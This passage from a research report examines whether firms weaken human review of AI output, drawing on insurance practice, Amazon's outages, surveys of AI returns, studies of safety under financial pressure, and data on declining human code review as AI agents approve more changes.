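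Insurers that do sell AI cover have begun to look for audit trails and for people who can override a model, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026). Jeff Kulikowski, who leads cyber and professional liability at the insurer Westfield Specialty, called human-in-the-loop protocols "a massive benefit and risk mitigator", especially in medical triage and lending. Kulikowski did not say how much such a protocol lowers the premium, and without a discount the shop in the example would still drop its clerk.

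Firms that lose insurance cover for AI might use less of it instead of checking it more. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that exclusions will have this effect. People would then keep doing the work themselves rather than only reviewing what AI produces.

### Amazon's outages

The case that firms will restore human checks is strongest when a failure is public and costs the firm itself money. A retailer whose website goes down loses sales within minutes, and some customers may not return. Amazon is the best-documented example, although the company disputes much of what journalists have reported.

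In December 2025, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that the company's AI coding agent Kiro had caused the failure. It also reported an earlier outage involving another AI tool. According to Futurism's account of the story, engineers in both cases had not required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon denies that the earlier outage affected AWS, and it blames the December failure on an engineer's misconfigured access, not on AI. But it confirms that it added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means the live systems that customers use). The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

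This supports the view fairly well, because Amazon made a second person's review compulsory after an interruption so minor that, by its own account, no customer asked about it.

The second episode is less clear. In March 2026, customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's retail site for about six hours. This was one of four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss them. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that they do not. In its own statement, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements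 for engineers who work with AI tools are false. It also says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had drawn bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

Other internal documents suggest that Amazon did slow some changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announced 90 days of "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the retail site, covering about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. The two accounts are compatible if the friction applied to every change in those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

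Limiting the measure to critical systems makes sense under the break-even rule. Suppose one change in 2,000 causes an outage, and a $100 review would catch 40% of the bad changes. If an outage costs $1 million, each review saves $200 on average, twice its cost. If an outage costs $10,000, each review saves only $2. A firm that learns from its failures in this way will restore checks on its critical systems and leave the others out.

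In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly soon do it badly. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he prefers to give each agent its own identity and limited permissions, and to hold whoever deploys it responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves each step. Brandwine works in security, not in the retail division, so this is not necessarily a reversal of the March measure. But it shows that a firm can respond to the same failures by strengthening other forms of oversight.

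Firms also learn little from experience when errors are rare. Suppose a firm makes 24,000 decisions a year and drops a check that prevented one disaster in every 50,000. It has a 62% chance of avoiding a disaster in the first year. Its managers would probably take that as evidence that the check was unnecessary, and might drop others.

### What firms say they will do

Two surveys by the technology news outlet VentureBeat suggest that firms became more cautious during summer 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers from organizations that deploy autonomous AI agents.

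| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some production changes without human review, or are building toward it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% combines 32% who already skip review for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who are still working toward doing so. Part of the fall could therefore reflect firms canceling plans to drop checks rather than restoring checks they had dropped.

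The August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that deploy agents. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. VentureBeat also surveyed a separate group each month.

People with the final say on AI purchases made up a larger share of respondents in August (53%) than in July (44%), but that does not explain the fall. In July, 88% of them were willing to go without review, which was above the average, so their larger share should have raised the total. Their own figure fell to 61% in August.

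The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Firms rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups of respondents probably differed in other ways too. The surveys are weak evidence of a trend, but the August answers still show that many firms already using agents have no plan to give up human approval.

Respondents had reason to be cautious. Among organizations that test AI before releasing it, 61% had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass the tests and then fail with customers in the previous twelve months. That figure is the share of organizations with at least one failure, not the share of features that failed, and firms that release more features are more likely to have one fail. Human reviewers might also have missed the same faults. Still, the finding gives managers reason to doubt that automated tests alone are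 enough.

Spending plans did not change in the same way. In August, 30% of respondents chose human review when asked which kind of spending on AI reliability would grow most, about the same as July's 31%. If firms keep human approval but don't pay for more reviewers as their agents produce more work, each approval will get less attention.

### Reviewers in name only

A law that requires a reviewer sets the number of reviews, but not how careful they are. Suppose the refund shop must have a clerk approve every draft, although the agent errs in only 1% of cases. A careful review costs $40 and saves the shop $12 on average, a net loss of $28. A quick glance costs $5, catches a tenth of the errors and saves $2 on average, a net loss of $3, so a shop that only wants to comply will choose the glance.

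Liability can also lead firms to keep a human reviewer mainly to take the blame. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering" and has called instead for human accountability at every stage of AI development. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work is meaningless if the reviewer doesn't understand it.

There is some evidence that accountability can improve review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Liability can therefore lead reviewers to catch more errors, as well as making each error more expensive for the firm. But accountability can only help if the accountable person has enough time to check and the power to reject the output.

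Some rules try to improve the quality of review, such as Washington's list of what a reviewer must evaluate. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Maryland looks at outcomes instead. Its insurers must file quarterly reports on the coverage they refuse, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise in refusals. A regulator can do this without knowing how long anyone spent on a case, but tracking increases will miss wrongful refusals that were always common.

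Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The researchers know of no published assurance scheme for advanced AI that requires people to understand the work in this way before it can continue.

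## Whether AI returns are weak and whether weak returns lead firms to cut checks

The idea that firms will cut human review to make AI profitable rests on the assumptions that most firms earn little from AI and that disappointed firms will respond by checking less. Survey results on the first assumption vary widely. Studies of airlines, workplace injuries and nursing homes give some support to the second, but disappointed firms could also respond in several other ways.

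### The claim that 95% of organizations got nothing

The best-known figure on AI returns is that 95% of organizations got no return from generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) published it in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

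The figure mainly describes software that a firm builds or buys for a specific task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had used one successfully. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. By comparison, 40% of organizations used general chatbots successfully.

Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that most of the 95% never ran a pilot, and that a quarter of the organizations that did run one succeeded. He also thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three organizations. Three of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%, even assuming a random sample. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report gives no data for the headline figure and discloses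 little about who took part. The report recommends AI agents as the remedy, and Wiblin notes that its authors develop such systems.

The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't pay. Challapally and colleagues also found that 90% of users preferred a human for the most critical work, so some firms may have held back out of caution rather than because a tool had failed.

### What executives report

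Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 748 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. They measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated it from the executives' estimates of AI's effects on revenue and employment:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

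| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| As revenue and employment imply | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The median firm's implied gain was zero in both years. Firms that had invested in AI did somewhat better than the average, with implied gains of 0.8% to 1.5% in 2025, depending on the sector.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two measures probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue, much as the J-curve would predict. In each sector, the gain that executives reported for 2025 roughly matches the gain implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts. These executives have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales, prices, costs and wages, but that doesn't show they can predict the effects of AI. They may also overestimate how much AI has already helped.

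A more recent survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of the delayed gains. It covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before, although the share of organizations scaling up AI had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, also unchanged from the year before. Yet 80% said AI had made them more productive. The survey doesn't rule out a delay, because it counts firms where AI had any effect on profit and would miss growth in that effect at firms that already had one.

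*The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares several other surveys. The consulting firm Deloitte found that 40% of companies had cut costs with AI and 20% had raised revenue. The Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective found positive returns at 74% of companies, but one of the researchers told Schatsky that the answers are best seen as reflecting the "vibe". The results depend heavily on the survey's definition of a return.

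| Survey | What counts as a return | Share with a return |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, 2025 | A task-specific tool with a marked and sustained effect | 5% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Lower costs | 40% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective, 2025 | A positive return, in the respondent's judgment | 74% |

The McKinsey and Deloitte surveys cover all kinds of AI, while the other two cover only generative AI.

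### Low returns and unmeasured returns

A small effect on the whole firm can still be a good return if the firm spent little. In the survey of financial executives, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A firm with those figures would recover its spending with extra profit of less than 0.1% of revenue, too little to notice in its annual results. Large firms spend more, but their median was only $300,000.

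Some firms haven't measured their returns. Schatsky describes a professional services firm that was pleased with how much its staff used an internal chatbot but had not measured whether they got more done. Another firm used AI to cut the time for valuing a client's asset from two weeks to a day or two. The faster valuation earns little extra by itself but makes the firm more likely to win any lucrative consulting work that follows, so looking only at the valuations would miss most of the benefit.

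An unmeasured gain is of little use to a manager who has to show a return. A vice president of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company told Challapally and colleagues that a tool that only helped the team work faster was hard to justify to the chief executive. Cutting human checks improves the accounts immediately, so a firm may do it to show a return on AI even when AI was already producing unmeasured returns.

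### Why more code has not meant as much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's gain carries over from one stage of software work to the next, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

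The figures below show how much activity increased with all three generations of tools, from those that suggest the next lines of code to agents that work on their own.

| Stage of work | Activity relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposed changes, normally reviewed before anyone merges them) | 2.5 times |
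| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at the later stages, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

To see what an elasticity of 0.25 implies, suppose that AI work and human work each start at 1 and count equally:

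output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

If a firm's AI work grows tenfold and its human work stays the same, output rises by only 26%, and further growth in AI work adds almost nothing. If the firm also doubles the capacity of the human steps, output reaches 2.5 times its original level. The firm therefore has a strong reason to speed up the human steps, and one way to do that is to skip some of the review.

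But human work here includes much besides review, such as deciding what to build and preparing a release, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the delay comes from review. The researchers also couldn't measure the quality of the software directly. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they concluded that AI tools need to ease the later constraints. A firm could do that by improving its review tools or by reviewing less.

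Faster review may not bring in much more money, either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to find them. Either way, a firm that dropped review to release more apps might find that few people used them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

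### How much of the gain goes on checking

In *AI at Work* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group survey, 52% of 8,989 regular AI users reported saving at least a full workday each week. Checking and correcting the output uses up some of the time saved.

Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, found that workers lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking output. HR Dive puts the figure at 37%, from a survey of 3,200 leaders and employees in November 2025. Fixing mistakes and rewriting content are more than review. Someone who rewrites a bad draft is finishing the job, so a firm that wants a good draft can't save that time by cutting a review step.

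In the survey for Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers reported saving 11 hours a week with AI and spending 6.4 hours making it useful. They said 2.2 of those 6.4 hours went to supervising its output, equal to a fifth of the time saved, and 2.3 to giving it context it lacked.

A firm's gain from ending this supervision depends on whether workers had already subtracted the 6.4 hours from the 11. If they had not, the net saving is 4.6 hours, and ending supervision would raise it by almost half, to 6.8. If they had, the saving would rise by a fifth, from 11 hours to 13.2. Both calculations overstate the benefit because they assume that errors nobody catches take up no time later.

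The two surveys' estimates also differ considerably. According to HR Dive, Workday estimated that highly engaged employees lost 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or a little over an hour a week. Glean's figure is about four hours a week, even without the time spent on context. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, and both companies sell workplace software that they present as better than generic AI tools. Checking probably uses up a noticeable part of the gain, but the share is uncertain.

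Saving hours also doesn't raise profit unless the firm produces and sells more or pays for fewer hours. Eberly reports in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* that 75% of the 6,000 workers in Glean's survey said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organization was performing significantly better because of it. Ending supervision would free more of workers' time, but the firm would still have to find a use for that time.

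### What else a disappointed firm can do

A firm that gets weak returns from an AI project can cancel it. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cites a finding by the research company S&P Global that firms abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. People usually then take the work back, which leaves no AI output to check. Weak returns can therefore reduce the amount of unreviewed AI work.

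Firms can also cut staff. Schatsky interviewed 30 executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they considered valuable. The most common benefits were reducing the labor needed for a task (91% of uses), shortening the time a process takes (64%), and improving quality (about 41%). Schatsky found the executives through personal contacts and asked about successes, so these percentages don't describe firms in general. Firms that need less labor for a task can also give people other work instead of cutting jobs. The accounting firm Aprio, for example, said that AI freed about 20,000 hours every four months, which it planned to use to grow without hiring.

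Job cuts have been less common than managers predicted. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Firms that do cut jobs can weaken review without deciding to. If ten people review AI output among their other duties and the firm keeps six of them, each of the six has two thirds more to review.

Firms can also respond by changing what they sell. Envisioning, a small consultancy, realized that AI could let anyone produce its research cheaply. It now gives the research to some clients for free and charges for live sessions in which executives discuss it. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most closely associated with aiming to improve products and reach customers. On a scale from 0 to 4, executives rated production efficiency 2.9 as a reason to invest in AI and lower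 labor costs 2.0. A firm that wants better products may be less tempted to drop the people who check them.

Finally, a firm can wait or spend more. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents expected their organizations to increase AI investment over the next year, even though profits had not followed. Some of Schatsky's executives felt they had to use AI because clients, competitors or their own boards expected it. About one in five McKinsey respondents said their organization had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, which is another way to improve the return without reducing review.

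### Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Researchers haven't yet compared firms' returns with how much of their AI's work people check. But in industries that record accidents or deaths, economists have studied whether firms neglect safety when money is short.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that, of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, the less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were among the smaller ones. This may be because airlines spend less on safety when profits fall, but poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

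Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried to separate the effect of money from that of management. They looked for changes in a firm's cash that had little to do with how it ran its workplaces, such as those from a temporary tax break on foreign profits that US companies brought home. Injury rates fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it or carried more debt. Firms with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so neglecting safety probably did not serve shareholders well.

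Firms that are doing well can also neglect safety to reach a target. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied firms that exactly met or narrowly beat the profits that stock analysts had forecast. Their employees' yearly rate of work-related injury or illness was about 12% higher than at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably (about one in 24 employees, compared with one in 27). Workloads rose at these firms, and managers cut spending that they could easily postpone. The difference in injury rates was larger where unions were weak and where a firm's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. Managers took more risks with safety when the firm bore less of the loss, which corresponds to a lower L in the break-even rule.

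The nursing-home study has the strongest design and the most serious result. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied Medicare patients in US nursing homes that these firms bought. A simple comparison would mislead, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so the researchers compared patients who lived closer to a home owned by private equity with patients who lived farther away, whose health should otherwise have been similar. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by about 11%. An earlier version of the study found that front-line nursing assistants provided about 3% less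 care time per patient.

New owners change many things at once, so the 11% isn't the effect of financial pressure alone. Still, the four studies use different methods and all suggest that when firms need money or must reach a target soon, they tend to spend less on protection whose benefits arrive later or go to someone else.

### How organizations drift toward the limit

In these studies, a workplace could become less safe without any manager deciding that it should. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization as working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, gives its staff more work than they can accept, or has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload acceptable. Both kinds of change move the organization toward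 the accident boundary, and people usually can't see exactly where that boundary is.

Extra layers of protection can hide a decline in oversight. Suppose a clerk and an auditor each catch 90% of the errors in refund decisions, and their misses are unrelated. Then 1% of errors get past both. If each becomes a little less careful because the other is there and catches only 70%, then 9% of errors get past both. Uncaught errors have risen ninefold, but each person has seen only a modest change in their own work, and most errors still don't reach a customer.

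Rasmussen offered a way to understand accidents but did not estimate how often organizations drift this far. His model suggests that oversight of AI could erode at both profitable and unprofitable firms, because managers prefer lower costs and staff prefer less tedious work. Weak returns would speed up the drift by increasing the pressure to cut costs.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The comparison is strongest on timing. A firm that reviews AI output, like one that maintains aircraft or staffs a nursing home, pays now to prevent a loss that may come much later. Review may be even easier to cut, because a wrong figure in an AI-written report may leave no trace, whereas a worker's injury is usually reported and often leads to a claim against the employer.

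Weak AI returns usually create much less financial pressure than the airlines and indebted firms in these studies faced, because those firms were short of money as a whole. A company with $46 million in revenue that wastes $35,000 on AI can still pay its reviewers. Most firms can also stop using an AI tool, whereas an airline that loses money on its flights can't stop flying. So weak AI returns alone probably give the typical firm only a modest push toward cutting checks.

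The result on profit forecasts may apply best to AI. The firms in Caskey and Ozel's study were close to the profit that investors expected, rather than failing. A chief executive who promised the board that AI would cut costs by 20%, and has reached 17%, is in a similar position. The pressure comes from the gap between the result and the promise, so it can be strong even when the return is good. It should be strongest just before managers report the result, when they have no time left to improve the product or redesign the work.

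### Whether strong returns could remove more checks

Strong returns could lead firms to remove more checks than weak returns would. The better the AI, the more a firm gains by speeding up the human steps that limit its output. In the formula above, doubling the capacity of the human steps raises output by 21% when AI work is at its original level, and doubles output when AI work has grown tenfold. Managers also find it easier to justify removing a reviewer when the AI has a good record, and they may be right to remove one if the AI's error rate has really fallen.

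Successful firms also use AI for more work. Suppose one firm earns little from AI, sends 1,000 items a week through it and has people check half of them. Another earns a lot, sends 20,000 through it and has people check 80%. The second firm checks a larger share but leaves 4,000 items a week unchecked, eight times as many as the first. If harm to outsiders depends on the number of errors, the successful firm may pose the greater risk.

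On the other hand, a profitable firm can afford more reviewers, and Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that firms spend some of their extra cash on safety. It also has more to lose if customers stop trusting a profitable product. In the McKinsey survey, the organizations with the largest profits from AI were more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check its output. Nearly three quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Only 92 respondents were in this group, and rules about when a person must check output also determine which output no person has to check. But the finding doesn't support the idea that firms earn high returns by simply removing human checks.

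Firms probably have the most incentive to cut human review when AI has greatly increased their output but profits are still short of what managers promised. Managers can see the work waiting for review and can easily believe that clearing it faster would bring in the missing profit. Many software companies may be close to this position, since AI has raised the amount of code they write much more than the number of releases.

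## What software companies have done to code review

Programmers leave unusually good records of human review. Many companies have long required a second programmer to approve a change before anyone merges it into the main program. Sites such as GitHub store every proposed change, called a pull request, along with who approved it, when, and what they wrote. These records show how review changed as AI increased the amount of code.

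### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, using company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so it was not short of money. The pressure came from a target, as it did at the firms that narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts and had more injuries.

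To estimate how much AI raised output, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares each developer with their own past, then adjusts for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI (up 30%), while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (up 10%). The estimated effect of AI is then 1.3 / 1.1, or about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers started in different months, so the researchers aligned them by starting date instead of calendar date. The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Their trends were similar before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

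A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as their use accumulated. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the company roughly met its target in the tenth month. However, the researchers can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

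This method can't show what caused the changes in review. Automated review reached all developers at about the same time, so there was no group without it to compare against. The figures on review show only what changed at the company.

### More reviews, but a smaller share reviewed

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

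These percentages are easy to misread because the total grew so much. The table converts them into counts per 100 pull requests the company used to have.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

By this calculation, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89), while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Both figures are approximate, because He and colleagues don't give the exact months for the starting percentages.

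The company gained reviewers, and its number of active developers also grew by about half (3.1 / 2.09). The number of reviewers therefore kept pace with the number of authors but not with output per author.

Most of the extra human reviews were silent approvals, where a person approves a change without commenting. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals had roughly doubled by the end. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need no comment and an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had more to read each time and more often left no written sign that they had read it.

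AI-authored changes were no more likely than others to skip human review. The difference after June 2025 was only 0.2 percentage points among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. People wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored changes and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first human review. Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI code more than human code. The comparison is weakest toward the end, when the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, leaving few others to compare them with.

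### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something broke, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If thinner review had let many more faulty changes through, that share should have risen. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored change, authors opened bug fixes more often than after other changes. But they opened new features more often by about the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

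This is some evidence that companies can do without many human checks. Either human reviewers had been catching few of the errors that lead to reverts, or the automated reviewers now caught them instead.

But reverts mostly reflect errors that show up quickly. A security hole can stay hidden for years, and code that is hard to understand makes later changes harder without causing a revert. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code. Much of the fall in human review came in 2026, only months before the data end. And although the share of changes reverted held steady, the number of changes grew, so reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%.

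### Decision, overload or confidence in automated review

A company can end up with less human review because managers decide to cut it, because there is more code than reviewers can check, or because the company concludes that automated review catches enough. If reviewers are overloaded, queues should lengthen before coverage falls. Managers who decide to cut review usually set a rule that starts on a certain date and covers certain kinds of change. To have good reason to trust automated review, a company would need to test what it catches, ideally before people stop looking. All three can happen at one company, as when managers cut review because reviewers are overloaded and then take reassurance from a test.

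At the company He and colleagues studied, the time pull requests took from first commit to merge grew through 2025, until the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours. The delays shrank in 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed the slow queue. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours or so before the rise, 114 at the peak, and still about 73 in 2026. The company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval late in the period, after the delays had grown.

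This order of events suggests that overload led to the decision to allow automatic approval. The researchers worked from records, which can't show whether managers also believed automated review was good enough. They also didn't estimate how much of the fall from 89% to 68% came from automatic approval.

The target may also have contributed, because a pull request that nobody read counted toward it as much as one that had been carefully reviewed. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Such high spending gives managers an obvious reason to dislike delays in getting code through review.

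### Companies that let AI approve changes

Several companies have published their own accounts of such decisions. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes the experience of Assembled, a software company where Wang is chief technology officer. After engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and the company merged only slightly more pull requests. It then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and merged pull requests reached 2.4 times their level before the agents. Output of large pull requests, which the automated reviewer generally didn't approve, rose 3.5-fold, presumably because people had more time to review them. Overload clearly led Assembled to remove some human checks, and this may have freed attention for the changes that needed it most.

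*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a more gradual change at the web-hosting company Vercel. One of its largest code repositories receives more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need a person's approval. An AI agent now reviews and merges 58% of them without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

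Vercel introduced the agent in stages. At first it only labeled each change as low or high risk, and staff spent about three weeks adjusting it until its labels agreed well enough with their own. Engineers could then see the labels and dispute them. After that, Vercel let low-risk changes go through without human review, but high-risk ones still need it. The rollout tested whether the agent could recognize risky changes, but did not measure how many faults people had been catching in the changes it called low-risk. Vercel sells such an agent, so it has an interest in the result.

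Other companies also let bots approve some changes. Stark, of the software company Ona, reports that the median time to a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes after a bot began approving low-risk changes in March 2026. A person still clicks the merge button, but the bot's review is the only one required for those changes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a system at Customer.io that approves changes within set thresholds and passes the rest to people.

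Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of the company's pull requests go through without a human reviewer. It argues that speed makes software safer, because engineers can more easily diagnose and undo a small change released minutes ago. This lowers L in the break-even rule.

Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* repeats two facts Intercom has offered in support. Engineers there reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to one part of the code, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones, and every past outage came from a change a person had approved. Neither fact shows that human review is unnecessary. If a person has to approve every change, every change that causes an outage will have been approved by a person, no matter how many outages reviewers prevented. The revert rates compare changes by author, not by whether anyone reviewed them, and engineers may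 give AI the simpler jobs.

In the largest reported case, Meta has automatically reviewed more than 535,000 changes, according to *RADAR*, an online summary of a paper from the company. Their revert rate was one thirteenth of the normal rate, and their incident rate was one fiftieth. But this system also picks out the safest changes, so its failure rates would be low even if its review caught nothing.

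Some organizations either ban or require human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which makes a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organization, require human review of every pull request.

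These accounts show that some companies have deliberately and openly cut human review. They can't show how common this is, because a company that regretted it has less reason to publish a post. The study by He and colleagues doesn't name the company it examined, so it could be one of the companies in these accounts.

### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually let outsiders propose changes. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. When every pull request counts equally, people reviewed a smaller share of those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of core contributors, so it probably comes from a few repositories with very many pull requests.

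| Pull requests merged, from June 2026 | Share with human review, every pull request equal | Share with human review, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| AI use detected | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| High-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" and describe them as using automation, but selected them by volume alone and did not check for AI use. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% from February 2026 onward. In repositories active throughout the study, however, the share was about 44% in June 2026.

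These few high-volume accounts explain the whole decline in coverage. A calculation from the study's monthly counts shows that people reviewed 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without those accounts, the share was 77% in both periods. The accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Maintainers may have been overloaded, or they may have decided that routine automated changes don't need a reviewer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study can also miss AI use that leaves no trace, so some of the "no AI" group probably used AI.

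Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, whether or not there were signs of AI use. Much of this is because pull requests became larger. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1, by a similar calculation. The line counts include machine-generated files that nobody would read closely, so the fall per line probably overstates how much reviewers' attention declined.

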